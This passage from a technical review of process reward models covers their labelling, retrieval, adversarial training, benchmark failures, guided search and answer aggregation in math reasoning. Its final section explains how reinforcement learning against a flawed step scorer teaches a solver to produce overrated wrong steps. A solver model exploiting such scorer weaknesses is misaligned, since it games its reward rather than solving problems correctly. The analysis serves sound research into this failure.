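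The rules require a judge that can follow long arguments. People who checked the judgements and the reasons given for them found 96.3% of o1's satisfactory, compared with 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Yang and colleagues therefore used o1-style judging to label 1.7 million steps for a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

They tested it on the steps of 800 long solutions to MATH and AIME 2024 problems.

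| PRM | Accepted steps that were correct (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.6 | 35.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 86.3 | 37.6 |
| PRM with the new labels | 85.0 | 80.6 |

Different PRMs failed in opposite ways on the same unfamiliar style. Skywork's PRM and Math-Shepherd rejected nearly two thirds of the correct steps, while more than a third of the steps that Qwen's PRM accepted were wrong. The new PRM had a better balance, but it also had an advantage because the researchers used both o1 and human markers to make the test labels.

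The new PRM also did best at choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems, at 81.6% compared with 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024 it tied with Math-Shepherd at 26.7%, or 8 of 30 problems. In a harder test on the same exam, a different solver wrote ten solutions per problem, at most two of them correct. The new PRM picked a correct answer for 16 problems, compared with 11 for Qwen's PRM.

Another comparison suggests that some of the benefit of training on later steps came from having more labels. Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on the same solutions but cut each off at its first error. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, this PRM reached 78.0% accuracy, against 79.2% with the later steps included. Adding more training solutions to make up for the lost labels also raised accuracy to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, training on later steps still had an advantage of two problems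 out of 30, which is too small to be sure the difference is real.

### Retrieving similar solved problems

A developer can also give the PRM worked examples when it judges an unfamiliar solution. Zhu and colleagues built RetrievalPRM to do this in two stages.

1. A program turns the problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with those of problems in a database and puts the most similar ones, with their labelled solutions, at the start of the PRM's input.
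2. The program collects solutions to a wider set of similar problems and searches them for steps that resemble the one under review. The PRM reads these just before it judges the step.

The measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In one example, the PRM judges a conversion of 5.5 minutes to seconds. The program retrieves a solution that converts 7.8 minutes to 46 seconds, a step correctly labelled "wrong". Searching for similar problems first helps avoid misleading matches, because p may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. The PRM is also instructed to ignore examples that do not help.

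The table shows first-error F1 on ProcessBench with and without retrieval. Zhu and colleagues trained both versions on PRM800K.

| Problem set | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| MATH | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Average | 59.9 | 65.8 |

Retrieving whole problems alone gave an average of 65.0, so the search for similar steps added little. The largest gain was on GSM8K rather than on the hardest problems, which may be due to the contents of the database. It combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd's data, which includes grade-school problems, so retrieval gave the PRM examples of a kind missing from its training. The database included no olympiad collections. By contrast, Gadetsky and colleagues found that their unsupervised training had its largest gains over a judge model on the two olympiad sets.

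The gain on MATH should be interpreted with some caution. Zheng and colleagues removed solutions from PRM800K because some of its problems also appear in ProcessBench. Unless a retrieval database is filtered in the same way, the PRM may be given a labelled solution to the problem it is judging.

Retrieval seems to reduce error neglect more than over-criticism. On Omni-MATH, the published averages imply that the version without retrieval found about 40% of first errors and accepted about 70% of flawless solutions. The version with retrieval found 53% and accepted 63%. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K accepted 86% of flawless solutions there but found only 30% of first errors.

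The method also takes more computing, because an ordinary PRM can score every step in one pass, while RetrievalPRM needs a new input for each step, with its own examples. RetrievalPRM's average of 65.8 was below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which came out a month earlier, was trained on better labels and used no retrieval. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that two problems can be similar in wording without requiring similar mathematics.

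### Training against deceptive errors

A fixed training set contains a fixed range of mistakes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a PRM against a second model, the generator, which learns to write errors that the PRM misses. The generator receives a correct step from a MATH solution and tries to turn it into a convincing wrong one. Each model then earns a reward:

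| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The models take turns to learn. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM does not forget older kinds of error. To keep training stable, each model maximises

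expected reward − τ × (distance from its starting behaviour) + c × (variety of its outputs)

where τ and c set the strength of the two adjustments. Without the term for variety, the generator could settle on a single trick. On a problem about rolling a die, it began by miscounting the odd faces. It later misread the conditions, and eventually took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

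A program checks whether the generator's step is really wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with those of the original solution. This avoids human labelling, but the program may mark a correct step as wrong because it takes another route, which would train the PRM to over-criticise. It may also accept a subtle error that closely resembles the original.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four solvers and compared it with the strongest trained alternative in their study, a PRM trained on tree-search data. The figures below are averages over the four solvers.

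| Problem set | Change in solver accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.9 |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance examination) | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
| AIME 2025 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |

The method helped on every set except MATH, which supplied the training solutions. We would expect this pattern if the method makes the PRM better at handling unfamiliar errors. The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper reports average improvements of 3.4 points overall and 5.3 on JEEBench, but its individual results average 2.3 and 3.1.

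The PRM still accepted some steps that used theorems where they do not apply. In one case, a solver applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate in sign. In another, a solver used Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function was concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too weak to invent such errors. Larger models improved the results, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the PRM. The generator also only alters steps in existing solutions, so it does not expose the PRM to new problems or to solvers that correct themselves.

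### Solutions by stronger models

Most of these measurements come from open PRMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judging solutions by models far weaker than those of late 2026. The solutions in ProcessBench, for example, come from Qwen and Llama models released in 2024. A PRM that can find those models' mistakes may miss a stronger solver's subtler ones.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on newer solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition for university students. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and judged 58% of the steps correct.

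Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a first-error F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. A model that was right on half of the flawed solutions and half of the flawless ones would score 50.

The published averages make it possible to work out which failures caused this. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average M and the harmonic mean H of two accuracies, one for correct and one for incorrect cases. The two accuracies must then be

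M ± √(M² − M × H)

They report these averages for finding the first error and for judging whether a whole solution is flawless. A flawless solution poses the same test in both tasks, since the PRM must accept every step. The accuracy that appears in both results therefore belongs to flawless solutions. This gives the following percentages:

| PRM | Flawless solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First errors found |
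|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 56 | 78 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 44 | 82 | 26 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 67 | 45 | 18 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 28 | 82 | 24 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 18 | 96 | 5 |

The larger Qwen PRM rejected at least one step in 78% of flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first error in only 28%. Many of its failures therefore came from rejecting the wrong step. The smaller Qwen PRM did much worse on both flawed and flawless solutions than on ProcessBench, where it found 62.7% of first errors and accepted 88.8% of flawless solutions.

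The same calculation for single steps suggests that the larger Qwen PRM accepted about 90% of correct steps and rejected only 22% of wrong ones. It could still reject most flawed solutions because they usually contain several wrong steps, and a solution is rejected if any one of its steps is.

Some of the decline may come from stricter marking. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or uses a result without enough justification, even if the result is true. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. The experts rejected the step, but an open general model from ByteDance accepted it. A PRM trained on problems with short numerical answers may never have learned to check for this level of justification.

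General-purpose models varied widely on the same test. GPT-5 had a first-error F1 of 69.7, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on ProcessBench, because it accepted almost everything. More reasoning helped the open model gpt-oss-120B, whose score for judging single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgements made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

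Even these stronger judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to find. Kong and colleagues' AdvancedMathBench includes newer judges but tests verdicts on whole proofs rather than PRM scores for each step.

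## Search: one problem, two reward models, two answers

Liu and colleagues show two beam searches for the same problem, which asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0s and 2s. A multiple of 30 ends in 0, and its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the number needs at least three 2s. The answer is 2220.

Both searches use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver. It produces 660, which contains two 6s, when guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, and 2220 when guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. The paper lists 890 tokens for the first search and 2,419 for the second.

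The Mistral version gave these scores:

| Step | What the solver wrote | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number must be divisible by 10 and 3, so it contains a 0 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 2 | The digits must add up to 6, the only possible sum divisible by 3 | 0.62 | Not quite, since 12 is also possible |
| 3 | 220 has a digit sum of 6 and is the smallest such multiple of 30 | 0.56 | No, the sum is 4 and 220 is not a multiple of 30 |
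| 4 | 220 × 3 = 660 is the number required | 0.87 | No, it contains 6s |
| 5 | The answer is 660 | 0.81 | No |

Three of the four failures appear here. The score of 0.42 for step 1 is over-criticism, and the 0.87 for step 4 is clearly error neglect. The PRM also shows localisation bias, because it gives its lowest score to a correct step, while the decisive error is the wrong digit sum in step 3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM rejects only step 1. Liu and colleagues blame a preference for short solutions, but a single wrong solution cannot show scoring bias.

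The Deepseek version scored a longer solution:

| Step | What the solver wrote | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number must be divisible by 2 and 3 | 0.85 | Yes, but it must also be divisible by 5 |
| 2 | It must end in 0, or it would not be even | 0.89 | No, numbers ending in 2 are even |
| 3 | Its digits must add up to a multiple of 3 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 4 | The smallest candidate is 200, but its digit sum is 2 | 0.85 | No, 20 is smaller |
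| 5 | The next is 220, with a digit sum of 4 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 6 | The next is 2200, with a digit sum of 4 | 0.91 | No, 2000 comes next |
| 7 | The next to try is 2020, with a digit sum of 4 | 0.88 | The sum is right, but the order is not |
| 8 | The next is 22000, which also fails | 0.88 | No, 2220 comes next |
| 9 | Try more 2s instead of more 0s | 0.91 | Yes |
| 10 | 2220 has a digit sum of 6 | 0.85 | Yes |
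| 11 | The answer is 2220 | 0.81 | Yes |

This PRM also neglects errors. It gives 0.91 to both a correct step and a wrong one, and its lowest score, 0.81, to the final line, which has the right answer. The solution reaches that answer despite its mistakes because the numbers it skips, 20 and 2000, are not multiples of 30. The other PRM also gives 0.81 to the final line of its solution, where the answer is wrong.

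These two searches are therefore weak evidence that the second PRM judges steps better. The solver also samples its steps at random, so another run with either PRM might have ended differently. The printed searches omit the steps that each PRM ranked lower, so we can't tell whether the first search discarded something better than 220.

### What each failure does to a search

| Failure | Best-of-N | Beam search |
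|---|---|---|
| Over-criticism | A correct solution loses, but others may remain | A correct partial solution disappears, along with every solution that would have continued from it |
| Error neglect | A wrong solution wins if its total score is the highest | A wrong partial solution stays, and its continuations compete for places in later rounds |
| Localisation bias | Often harmless under the minimum rule | The search may drop a solution at a correct step or extend it past a wrong one |
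| Scoring bias | The PRM favours one style among finished solutions | The PRM favours that style at every step |

In the search that ended in 660, the low score for step 1 did no visible harm, because beam search only compares candidates with each other and the other first steps presumably scored no higher. The search went wrong at steps 3 and 4, where incorrect steps scored high enough to stay in the beam.

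The effect of scoring bias can grow quickly over a search. Suppose short and long steps are equally good, but the PRM's scores make a short step 1.5 times as likely as a long one to survive each round. After ten rounds, a solution made only of short steps is about 58 times as likely to have survived as one made only of long steps.

### A ceiling for best-of-N

Taking more samples does not always compensate for error neglect. Agrawal and colleagues, whose paired training reduced error neglect on PRMBench, prove this for a simplified PRM that accepts or rejects whole solutions. With such a PRM, best-of-N picks at random from the accepted solutions.

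Let p be the share of the solver's solutions that are correct, and α the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, the accepted pool contains correct and wrong solutions in the proportion p to (1 − p)α. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a pool of 100 solutions contains 30 correct and 70 wrong solutions. The PRM accepts all 30 correct solutions and 35 of the wrong ones, so 30 of the 65 accepted solutions, or about 46%, are correct. A larger pool has the same proportions, so generating more solutions cannot raise accuracy above about 46%.

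For false negatives, Agrawal and colleagues reach a milder conclusion. If the PRM never accepts a wrong solution but rejects a share β of the correct ones, best-of-N succeeds whenever the pool contains an accepted solution. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p(1 − β))^N

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the chance of accepting at least one correct solution is 73% for 8 solutions and 99% for 32. False negatives only slow the search in this case, because sampling more solutions makes up for them.

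That conclusion depends on there being no false positives. When a PRM makes both kinds of error, the derivation in the paper's appendix gives a ceiling of

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

If α and β are both 0.5 and p is 0.3, the ceiling falls from 46% to 30%, which is no better than picking a solution at random. False negatives reduce the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and more sampling does not restore it.

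There is still a practical reason to work on false positives first. The ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α. Halving α doubles this ratio, whereas a PRM that already accepts 95% of correct solutions can raise 1 − β only slightly. If p were 0.3 and the PRM's error rates on PRMBench applied to whole solutions, the paired training would raise the ceiling from 37% to 44%. The ceiling would have reached 46% if the training had not also added false negatives.

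Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring solution, so adding candidates works like raising the cut-off. Accuracy can exceed the ceiling if correct solutions dominate the very highest scores, but it can fall as N grows if a few wrong solutions score higher than any correct one.

### Pruned branches

False negatives are more serious in beam search, even if the PRM never overrates a wrong step. Suppose only one branch leads to the right answer, and the PRM has a 10% chance of rejecting it at each of ten steps. The branch has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of surviving all ten. If the search drops it at step 3, sampling more continuations of the remaining branches cannot bring it back.

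A lone correct branch is the worst case. If the solver offered two correct continuations at every step and the PRM rejected each independently 10% of the time, at least one would survive all ten steps 90% of the time. But the two are often similar, so a PRM that rejects one will tend to reject the other. A developer can also restart the search from the beginning. Three independent searches would find the lone branch at least once 72% of the time, but the developer would then need a way to choose among their answers.

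*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how both kinds of error build up in a search. It models a score as the true value of a partial solution plus a fixed bias and random noise. A greedy search, which keeps only the top candidate, goes wrong as soon as a wrong continuation outscores every correct one. The chance of avoiding this throughout a solution is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks add up over a long solution.

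The more candidates a PRM scores, the more likely it is to overrate a wrong one. If each wrong continuation has an independent 2% chance of outscoring every correct one, the chance that at least one does so is 6% with three wrong continuations and 70% with 60. A wider beam helps because a search that keeps four candidates loses every correct branch only if four wrong ones outrank all the correct ones.

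The argument has a limit, because a larger pool normally contains more correct continuations too. If their share stays the same and their expected score is higher than that of the wrong ones, the purely random noise that Joo and Klabjan assume eventually stops mattering, because the top-scoring steps become mostly correct. Extra candidates do lasting harm when the PRM consistently overrates a particular kind of wrong step, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

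### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether guided search keeps its advantage as the search grows. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. They guided the searches with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data or an outcome value model, which learns from final answers alone to predict whether a partial solution will succeed.

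The researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the solver writes separate solutions. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, and the researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution had the right answer. Beam search tried eight candidate steps for each partial solution it kept, so it generated far more text than repeated sampling.

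Guided search beat repeated sampling when each method produced one solution. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided searches started more than 20 points ahead, but repeated sampling had overtaken them by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and it led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the searches guided by the outcome value model at 4 solutions. At 32, it led them by about 20 points and the PRM-guided searches by almost 30.

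The next table shows how many points guided search gained or lost compared with repeated sampling, using DeepSeekMath. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. In the last two rows, the models had not been trained on any problems of the level tested.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
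| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Leaving a level out of the training data increased these losses by 6 to 9 points with the value model, but by only 1 to 2 points with the PRM.

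Coverage makes guided search look worse than final accuracy might. Branches of a beam search share their early steps, so the finished solutions resemble each other. Suppose each method generates 32 solutions per problem. Search gets all 32 right on 60% of the problems and none on the rest, while repeated sampling gets exactly one right on 85% of them. Repeated sampling has better coverage, but a developer with an imperfect way of choosing among the solutions would get more right answers from search. Coverage is the right measure when a program can recognise a correct solution, as in computer-checked proofs.

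### Misranked candidates

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They counted a failed search as a selection failure if it had valid candidates at some step and kept none of them. They counted it as a generation failure if the solver had produced no valid candidate. In searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, selection caused between 77% and 89% of the failures. These figures are for the value model only.

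The test probably overstates the share attributable to selection. Completing 64 candidates 16 times each gives 1,024 chances of a lucky success. If one attempt in a thousand reached the right answer from bad steps, at least one success would occur 64% of the time, and the search would then appear to have discarded a valid path.

A second experiment looked only at the first step and enlarged the pool to as many as 256 candidates. More problems then had a valid candidate, but the PRM and the value model became little better at keeping one, and sometimes became worse. Keeping 16 candidates instead of fewer narrowed this gap but did not close it. In full searches guided by the value model, most selection failures occurred where valid candidates were rare, which helps explain why guided search loses most on hard problems.

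Replacing strict ranking with a lottery weighted towards high scores made the search more likely to keep a valid path. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the lottery favours high scores. At a temperature of 10, the success rate of the selection step rose by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on each of the two unfamiliar sets. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate at that temperature is at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. A nearly random choice of eight candidates therefore kept a valid path more often than choosing the eight with the highest scores. Varied selections have an advantage on this measure because one valid path among the eight is enough, but the result is still strong evidence against the ranking.

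### Does search beat simpler methods with better PRMs?

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their Math-Shepherd data was noisy and lacked some labels, so a better PRM might have done well. Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven PRMs supports this. Searches that chose each step did better than best-of-N with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, but usually did worse with Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow PRMs, which made Llama's searches worse than majority voting.

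Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve to results on MATH:

search accuracy = 7.66 × log(error-finding score) + 44.31

The error-finding scores come from the Qwen team's evaluation of PRMs. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a PRM's error-finding score is associated with a rise of about 5 points in search accuracy. The curve is based on only a few PRMs, which also differ in size and training data, so it does not show that better error detection caused the improvement.

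Search may not help even when the PRM is strong. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 problem sets.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, last score | 72.7 |
| Best of 8, minimum score | 72.2 |
| Beam search, two versions | 71.8 and 71.9 |
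| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search, two versions | 46.0 and 48.1 |
| Perfect choice among 8 | 79.8 |

Monte Carlo tree search chooses which branch to explore using the scores of finished solutions already reached from that branch. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, and it finished fewer solutions than the other methods. Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search was significantly different from best-of-N, but both used many more tokens.

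Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early scores. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on unfamiliar problems. Some of the gap between early and late steps is unavoidable. A solver can make a mistake after a correct early step, so even perfect judgements of early steps would predict the outcome less well. Either way, beam search relies on early scores, while best-of-N can use the last one.

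Liu and colleagues may have found more benefit because they used different solvers. In their tests, small solvers gained most from step-by-step search, while large ones did better with best-of-N because they made fewer mistakes that needed pruning. Cinquin and colleagues used a solver trained specially for mathematics, which solved most of the problems without search.

### Matching the method to the PRM

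Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a search method for each combination of solver, PRM and problem difficulty, which they call "reward-aware" scaling. They consider three methods: best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search. Given 16 candidates, ordinary beam search might keep the four highest-scoring ones overall, which may all continue from the same mistake. Diverse verifier tree search instead divides the candidates into four separate trees of four and keeps the highest-scoring one in each, so one overrated branch cannot fill the whole beam.

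For solvers with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked best on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. Between 7 and 32 billion, the divided search did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search was still better on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for three of the solvers.

| Solver | One solution (%) | Majority vote (%) | Best choice of method (%) |
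|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

These gains may be smaller in practice, because Liu and colleagues define the best method as the one most likely to give the right answer, and a developer with new problems has to guess which one that is. Their finding that beam search helps small solvers on hard problems seems to conflict with the losses that Yu and colleagues measured on such problems. But Liu and colleagues used stronger PRMs and focused on final accuracy instead of coverage, which could explain the difference.

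### Keeping different branches alive

Joo and Klabjan propose a selection rule for beam search that needs no retraining of the PRM. It assumes that a PRM that overrates one partial solution probably overrates similar ones too. Their method, maximin search, keeps the m partial solutions with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(m + 2 × total similarity of all pairs)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of each partial solution. B sets the strength of the penalty, and the method estimates it from how much the scores vary within each solution.

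Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. Two are almost identical and score 0.90 and 0.89, while the third uses a different approach and scores 0.80. With B = 0.3, the near-identical pair has a value of 1.79 − 0.60 = 1.19. The 0.90 and 0.80 candidates have a similarity of 0, and together they have a value of 1.70 − 0.42 = 1.28. Ordinary beam search would keep the near-identical pair, while maximin search would keep the 0.90 and 0.80 candidates.

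Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. These are its results on 500 MATH problems:

| Solver | Parallel solutions | Best-of-N (%) | PRM-guided beam search (%) | Maximin search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

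Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons across four problem sets. The paper reports average gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search, but these are relative gains and depend heavily on two AIME sets of 30 problems each. In one AIME comparison, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a difference of little more than two problems. The gains on MATH, which ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 points, are a better guide.

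Maximin search was also less sensitive to noisy scores. On a sample of 100 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced its accuracy by 1.4% and that of ordinary guided search by 12.7%. Random noise is an easier test than a consistent preference for a certain kind of mistake.

Another remedy is to let the search backtrack. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how small scoring errors accumulate when it cannot. Suppose a program should write strings in which *a* and *b* are equally likely, but its scorer overrates *a* by 10%. The program then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, this produces nearly ten extra *a*'s, about as much as the count would normally vary by chance.

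Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm treats partial solutions as points on a tree. At each move, it may add the next piece of text or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores and the language model. They prove that, under certain conditions on the scoring errors, the errors do not grow with the length of the text.

Backtracking could be especially useful with a PRM that detects mistakes one step late. Its scores cannot help choose the current step, but a low score on the next step can send the search back. The paper gives a simplified example in which every score arrives a step late and ordinary guided sampling does not benefit from the scores. Its experiments cover artificial tasks, bracket sequences, constrained text and test cases for Python programs, so it is still unknown whether the method helps with mathematical solutions.

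### Combining scores with votes

On MATH, Liu and colleagues compared seven ways to choose an answer when a search ends with several finished solutions.

| How the answer is chosen | Skywork-PRM-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Solution with the highest minimum score | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| Solution with the highest last score | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Solution with the highest average score | 85.8 | 87.8 |
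| Vote weighted by minimum score | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Vote weighted by last score | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| Vote weighted by average score | 86.8 | 87.6 |

With Skywork's PRM, choosing the solution with the highest score lowered accuracy by up to 3.8 points, and weighted voting recovered the loss. With Qwen's PRM, the selection rule made little difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judge model that filtered its training labels, making its high scores more trustworthy. For both PRMs, the best rule beat majority voting by only 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. But the PRMs may have contributed earlier. Majority voting ignores scores, so its different results in the two columns suggest that each PRM had guided the search that produced the solutions.

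A weighted vote normally adds up the scores for each answer, so even a solution with a very low score counts slightly in favour of its answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, argue that it should count against it. They derive the best weight for a solution with score s as

log(P(s if correct) / P(s if wrong)) + log(q(m − 1) / (1 − q))

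The first term is negative when the score is more common among wrong solutions than among correct ones. In the second term, q is the solver's chance of answering correctly and m is the number of different answers proposed. The derivation assumes that solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely, but neither is true when a solver keeps making the same mistake.

These quantities are hard to estimate for a single problem, and a simpler rule worked better:

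weight = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(b / (1 − b))

The threshold b comes from a set of problems with known answers. Suppose five solutions to the multiple-of-30 problem give 660, each with a score of 0.20, and one gives 2220 with a score of 0.90. Majority voting returns 660. An ordinary weighted vote also returns 660, because the scores total 1.0 for 660 and 0.9 for 2220. With b = 0.5, each solution for 660 has a weight of −1.39 and the one for 2220 has a weight of 2.20, so the vote returns 2220.

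Kuang and colleagues tested this with several PRMs. The results below are averages over five solvers, each of which generated 32 solutions to every MATH problem.

| PRM | Best-of-N (%) | Majority vote (%) | Ordinary weighted vote (%) | Calibrated vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model, PRM800K data | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
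| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |

The calibrated vote did best with all four. With the Mistral version, which had guided the search to 660, it gained 3.2 points over the ordinary weighted vote, so the PRM's scores contained useful information that simply adding them up did not use. With the PRM trained on PRM800K, it gained almost nothing, and best-of-N with that PRM's scores did much worse than majority voting. Averaged over 35 combinations of solver and PRM, the calibrated vote matched the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on a large set of MATH problems and 21.3% on a smaller one.

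Calibration needs a solver, a PRM and a set of solved problems, but no further training of either model. The best threshold differed between solvers, so a developer who changes the solver should repeat the calibration. A single threshold cannot correct a PRM that overrates wrong solutions to one problem and underrates correct solutions to another.

### Search with a retrained PRM

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether their retrained Qwen PRM also improves search. They ran best-of-N and beam search on 100 MATH problems, AIME 2024 and a set of programming tasks, and chose the final answer by an ordinary weighted vote. They report gains over the original PRM of up to 22% for beam search and up to 33% for best-of-N. On MATH, the improvement was especially large with a Llama solver, whose style was less familiar to the PRM than the Qwen solver's.

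Gains that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 100 problems, but they are the largest across the experiments, not averages. The retrained PRM could improve search despite being more over-critical, because search depends on how the PRM ranks candidates rather than on a cut-off. Retraining may have lowered the scores of wrong steps more than those of correct ones.

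## Training a solver on flawed step scores

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the solver. The solver writes solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and training makes the solver write high-scoring steps more often. If the PRM overrates a certain kind of wrong step, the solver learns to write that kind more often. Its solutions also become less like those the PRM was trained on, which tends to make the scores less reliable.

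Rare PRM weaknesses are also more likely to affect training than a single search. Suppose a PRM badly overrates a mistake that appears in one solution in 1,000. Fewer than 1% of best-of-8 searches would include that mistake. A training run that samples 512 solutions per update would include it about once every two updates, and each high score would reinforce it, making the solver repeat it more often.

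### How an error in a score grows

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a standard formula. Training methods often reward high scores but penalise the solver for moving away from its original behaviour, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The solver that balances the two perfectly writes a step with a score of r with probability

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

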